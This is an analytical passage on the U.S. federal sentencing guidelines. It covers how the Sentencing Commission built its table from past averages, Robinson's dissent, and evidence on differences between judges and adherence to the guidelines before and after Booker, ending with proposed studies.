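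Before 1987, each judge chose a sentence within wide legal limits. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites a 1974 study in which a defendant who got three years from one judge would have got twenty from another. Parole officials then decided how much of the sentence the offender served. Nagel (1990), a member of the U.S. Sentencing Commission, recalls in *Structuring Sentencing Discretion* that a twelve-year sentence meant four years served. In 1984, Congress set out to abolish federal parole and created the Commission to write guidelines that would make similar offenders' sentences more alike.

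### Working out a sentence

The table has 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the offender's criminal record. Each cell gives a range in months. This extract comes from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which leave the table unchanged.

| Offence level | Category I (little or no record) | Category II | Category III | Category VI (longest record) |
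|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12–18 | 15–21 | 18–24 | 33–41 |
| 15 | 18–24 | 21–27 | 24–30 | 41–51 |
| 21 | 37–46 | 41–51 | 46–57 | 77–96 |
| 27 | 70–87 | 78–97 | 87–108 | 130–162 |

Robinson (1987), in *Dissenting View of Commissioner Paul H. Robinson*, gives an example from the original guidelines. A man counterfeits $25,000. The offence starts at level 9 and the amount adds 4, for a total of 13. If he has no record, his range is 12 to 18 months. If a court sentenced him to 14 months for the same crime three years ago, he gets three criminal history points, which put him in category II and raise the range to 15 to 21 months. Under the binding system, the judge could choose any sentence in that range, but could go outside it only if the case had some feature the Commission had not adequately considered.

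The U.S. Sentencing Commission explained in 1987 that adding six levels roughly doubles a sentence. Each level therefore multiplies the sentence by about the sixth root of 2, or 1.12, so a weapon that adds three levels lengthens it by about 41 per cent, whether the crime is minor or serious. A judge who thought a weapon deserved an extra two years whatever the crime would need a different formula. As with rules A and B, choosing the arithmetic means taking a view about how different considerations combine.

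### Where the numbers came from

The Commission started from how judges had been sentencing. It had summary records of nearly 100,000 convictions over two years, including about 40,000 from 1985. For 10,500 of the 1985 cases, it also had the detailed reports that judges receive before sentencing, and it asked the Bureau of Prisons how long each offender had served or was likely to serve. Its staff then estimated the typical time served by a first-time offender convicted at trial. Few of the 40,000 cases involved such an offender, so the staff relied heavily on a statistical model. Under the model, a first-time offender who robbed a bank of $5,000 was at about level 21 if he went to prison. Being armed added three or four levels, and pleading guilty subtracted about as many.

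This was much like Goldberg's model of 29 psychologists' averaged ratings. The Commission acknowledged that the sentencing model gave a composite picture that matched no single judge's criteria, because one judge might be lenient with drug users, another harsh and a third indifferent. It also said that guidelines based on averages would not reproduce past practice, because they were meant to reduce the number of very lenient and very harsh sentences.

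It departed from many of the averages too.

| Offence | How the 1987 guidelines treated past sentences |
|---|---|
| Larceny | Lowered the average slightly |
| Embezzlement, fraud, tax evasion | Raised the average to match larceny |
| Robbery of an individual | Treated it almost like bank robbery, which judges had punished more heavily |
| Murder, aggravated assault, rape | Raised sentences substantially |
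| Drug offences, money laundering | Raised sentences sharply, following recent legislation |
| Firearms offences | Found the statistics of little use, read case files and wrote rules reasonably consistent with past sentences |
| National defence offences | Had few cases, so relied on statutes and anecdotal evidence |

For larceny and firearms, the Commission mostly recorded existing practice, whereas for drugs and white-collar crime it set new policy. Robbery is harder to classify. Judges had given considerably longer sentences for robbing a bank than for robbing a person, even after the staff allowed for other differences between the cases. A faithful model of their decisions would have kept this gap, but the Commission found no persuasive reason for it. It therefore largely removed the gap, treating a regular feature of judges' decisions as a mistake.

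### The case against averages

Robinson, a law professor, thought the Commission should not have based the guidelines on past averages at all. His most serious objection was that an average of rational sentences can be irrational. He describes a young addict who sells drugs to acquaintances to pay for his habit. One judge imposes a long sentence to deter other sellers, while another imposes a short one followed by supervised treatment, hoping to cure the addiction. If the sentences are ten years and six months, the average is just over five years, which is too short to deter other sellers as the first judge intended and includes none of the second judge's treatment.

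Robinson had three further objections. First, Congress had told the Commission not to be bound by average sentences and to develop its own ranges. Second, the data were poor, partly because the averages covered only people who went to prison. In the Commission's figures, for example, only a third of first-time offenders who embezzled $5,000 from a bank went to prison. Those who did were at about level 9, or 4 to 10 months, but the average for the whole group was two or three months. The Commission's research director told Robinson that he believed the staff had sometimes reduced the figures to allow for those who avoided prison, but Robinson could not establish when or how. Third, the guidelines left judges so much discretion that they would have little reason to follow their colleagues' averages.

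He also doubted that the guidelines followed past practice. About half of offenders had been receiving penalties other than prison, but the guidelines prescribed prison for all but the most minor cases. He wanted the Commission to decide what sentences were for, derive the ranges from that, and only then compare them with past sentences to find points to reconsider. Minnesota and Washington had already rejected basing their guidelines on past practice.

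The Commission replied that people who disagree about the purpose of punishment can still accept distinctions that judges and legislators have drawn over many years. This is a reasonable defence of counting injuries and weapons, which most judges agreed should lengthen a sentence. But it doesn't help with the addict, because one judge sees addiction as a reason for a longer sentence and another sees it as a reason for a shorter one. Averaging their sentences hides that disagreement without settling it, and once the table is binding, both judges have to impose a sentence that neither would have chosen.

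### Sentences before and after *Booker*

The guidelines took effect in November 1987, but Nagel notes that they were not fully in force until the Supreme Court upheld them in January 1989. Under the guidelines, a judge could raise the range by finding facts that no jury had considered. In *Booker*, the court held that this violated the right to a jury trial unless the defendant had admitted the facts (Baron-Evans, *The Continuing Struggle*, 2006). It therefore struck out the provision that made the range mandatory. In 2007 the court loosened the system further. It told appeal courts in *Gall* to defer more to sentences outside the range, and in *Kimbrough* it let judges leave the range because they disagreed with the Commission's policy.

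The U.S. Sentencing Commission counted about 64 per cent of sentences within the guideline range in 2001, and about 72 per cent after Congress restricted departures in 2003. In the year after *Booker*, the share fell to about 62 per cent, roughly its 2001 level. The Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* shows that it later fell further, to 48.6 per cent in the 2016 fiscal year and 41.9 per cent in 2022, before rising to 51.5 per cent in 2025.

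The overall figure depends on which crimes reach the courts, so the recent rise doesn't show that judges are following the table more often. Immigration offences made up 38 per cent of cases in 2025, and 70 per cent of those sentences were within the range, compared with 40 per cent for all other crimes. Some ranges are also easy to stay within. At level 8 or below, a first offender's range is 0 to 6 months, so even a sentence of no prison time counts as following the table.

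Some sentences fall outside the range for reasons other than the judge's disagreement with it. In 25 per cent of the 2025 cases, prosecutors had sought or agreed to a lower sentence, often because the defendant had helped them or pleaded guilty early. Judges went below the range without the prosecution's agreement in about 19 per cent of cases and above it in about 5 per cent. Local practice varies widely. In the Western District of Texas, 76 per cent of sentences were within the range, compared with 12 per cent in the Northern District of California.

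Average sentence lengths are hard to compare across the three periods. Yang reports that Anderson, Stith and Kling found an expected gap between two judges of 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and 11 per cent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. These figures imply average sentences of about 29 and 35 months in the 25 cities they studied, but the end of parole meant offenders served more of any given sentence. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History of Federal Sentencing Law and Policy* says the average has risen since *Booker*, but prosecutors can raise the average by bringing more serious cases, even if judges treat each crime as before.

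The evidence on differences between judges is better, because many courthouses assign cases at random. If a judge there has heard enough cases and gives longer sentences on average, the difference probably comes from the judge. Yang matched more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009 with the judges who sentenced them. (The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), uses almost 400,000.) A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Kimbrough* and *Gall*.

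We can roughly compare this with the earlier figures. If judges' severity follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average gap between two judges picked at random is

2s / √π ≈ 1.13s

Yang's figures therefore imply a gap of about 2.9 months before *Booker* and 6.0 months after *Kimbrough* and *Gall*. The second figure is larger than the 4.9 months found before the guidelines existed, although it may be no larger as a share of the average sentence. The studies cover different courts and use different methods, so the comparison is weak evidence. But it gives no sign that eighteen years of binding guidelines made judges more likely to agree after the guidelines became advisory.

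### What else changed

A first offender at level 21 had the same range of 37 to 46 months on the day before *Booker* and the day after. Because the formula hadn't changed, it can't explain why judges' sentences then diverged. In Hart's terms, the table was no longer the final scorer. Much of the earlier agreement among judges had therefore depended on the table's authority.

But *Booker* reduced that authority without removing it. Judges must still calculate the range before they choose a sentence, and appeal courts may presume that a sentence within it is reasonable. Comparing sentencing before and after the ruling can therefore show how judges act under a strong duty to follow the table and a weaker duty to consider it, but not what they would do with a table that had no official standing.

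The formula has also changed since 1987. The range for a first offender at level 8 was 2 to 8 months and is now 0 to 6. The Commission has repeatedly revised the rules that assign levels to crimes, and its 2026 amendments delete 26 adjustments that no court had applied in five years. A judge who stays within the range today may be following a different standard from one who did so in 1990.

Prosecutors adapted too. Some charges carry a minimum sentence that binds the judge even if the table gives a lower range, and a prosecutor can add such a charge before trial. Yang found that prosecutors' use of these minimums was a prominent source of the differences in sentences. Some of the discretion that *Booker* gave judges may therefore have ended up with prosecutors, and some of the variation that looks like judges' preferences may reflect how local prosecutors choose charges.

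### A number that no longer binds

Judges may also have continued to think in terms of the table out of habit. A judge who had spent fifteen years giving first-time bank robbers about 40 months may have come to feel that the crime deserved 40 months. After *Booker*, the judge could give 20 months, but might still have thought of that as a 50 per cent reduction. Slovic's gamblers relied on a starting number in much the same way when they priced bets.

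If this happens, a formula can change judgment without binding it. The slow decline in sentences within the range is consistent with judges gradually losing a habit and new judges starting with less of it. It is also consistent with a slow response to *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, or with changes in the cases that prosecutors brought.

Even sentences that depart from the table can depend on it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) measured the average percentage difference between each judge's sentences and the bottom of the guideline range. On that measure, a judge is lenient if their sentences are low compared with the table. This is sensible for comparing colleagues, but it would miss a change that had affected them all. If the guidelines made every judge think that fraud deserved twice as long in prison as before, the gaps between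 judges could stay the same.

Judges seem to like having the table as advice. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75 per cent of district judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3 per cent preferred the mandatory one. This suggests that most did not feel they were carrying out someone else's policy. They may have found the range a useful check on their own judgment, or they may have used it for so long that it had come to seem like their own judgment. The second would be value capture, and to the judges it would feel much like the first.

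The latest reform makes the guideline range more prominent. Judges used to calculate the range, then consider the Commission's list of reasons for departing from it, and finally weigh the broader factors set by Congress. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that courts had come to rely more on the broader factors and less on departures. Since 1 November 2025, the guidelines have omitted the middle step and most of the listed reasons, although the Commission says that judges may still consider the same facts. Ifrah Law's *White-Collar Sentencing Under the Amended Guidelines* notes that the range remains the "starting point and initial benchmark". Judges now go straight from the range to the broader factors, with less official guidance on when the range is a poor fit. The figures for fiscal year 2025 can't show whether this has affected sentences, because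 that year ended a month before the change.

Sentences for the crimes that the Commission deliberately punished more heavily in 1987 might show the table's influence. If judges had kept their old standards, they should now sentence outside the range more often for those crimes than for firearms offences, where the original rules stayed close to past practice.

| Crime, fiscal 2025 | Within range | Lower sentence for helping prosecutors | Variance based on broader factors |
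|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 50.0% | 5.2% | 41.1% |
| Drug trafficking | 29.0% | 19.5% | 43.2% |
| Money laundering | 27.8% | 23.5% | 43.5% |
| Tax | 24.7% | 14.9% | 57.9% |

The first column seems to show that they do, but much of the gap for drugs and money laundering comes from defendants who helped prosecutors. Judges used variances for those crimes only slightly more often than for firearms. Variances are much more common only for tax crimes, and even that difference is hard to interpret because of later amendments and because prosecutors request some variances. The figures are consistent with judges remembering an older standard for tax evasion and having lost one for drugs, but they don't establish either.

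### Evidence that would settle it

Court records could show whether judges respond to the number itself. The 2026 amendments include adjustments for inflation. Suppose one adjustment moved a fraud of a certain size from level 16 to level 14, lowering a first offender's range from 21–27 months to 15–21. If sentences for frauds of that size fell by about six months, judges would be following the range, since the crime had not changed. If sentences stayed the same, judges would be responding to the crime. Researchers could also compare judges appointed before and after *Booker* in courthouses that assign cases at random. If the judges appointed earlier stayed closer to the table, their years under the binding system would be a likely reason, though the two groups might also differ in age and politics.

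These comparisons would still not separate a changed standard from a duty to start with the range. For that, judges would have to sentence cases without seeing one. The Commission's 10,500 files from 1985 would be ideal, because each contains a detailed account of the case, and the sentence predates the guidelines. Researchers could remove the sentence and give the file to three groups:

- federal judges who worked under the binding table
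- federal judges appointed since *Booker*
- state judges who have never used the federal table

Embezzlement and larceny would be useful to compare because the Commission raised sentences for the first and slightly lowered them for the second. In 1985, only about a third of first-time offenders who embezzled $5,000 from a bank went to prison. Suppose the state judges would now imprison 40 per cent of them and the longest-serving federal judges 70 per cent, while both groups treated larceny alike. A general change in attitudes to white-collar crime could explain the rise to 40 per cent, but probably not the further rise to 70. The federal judges would be applying the Commission's standard from memory, though nothing required them to. If they instead imprisoned about 40 per cent as well, the table would have governed their sentences for years without changing what they thought embezzlers deserved.
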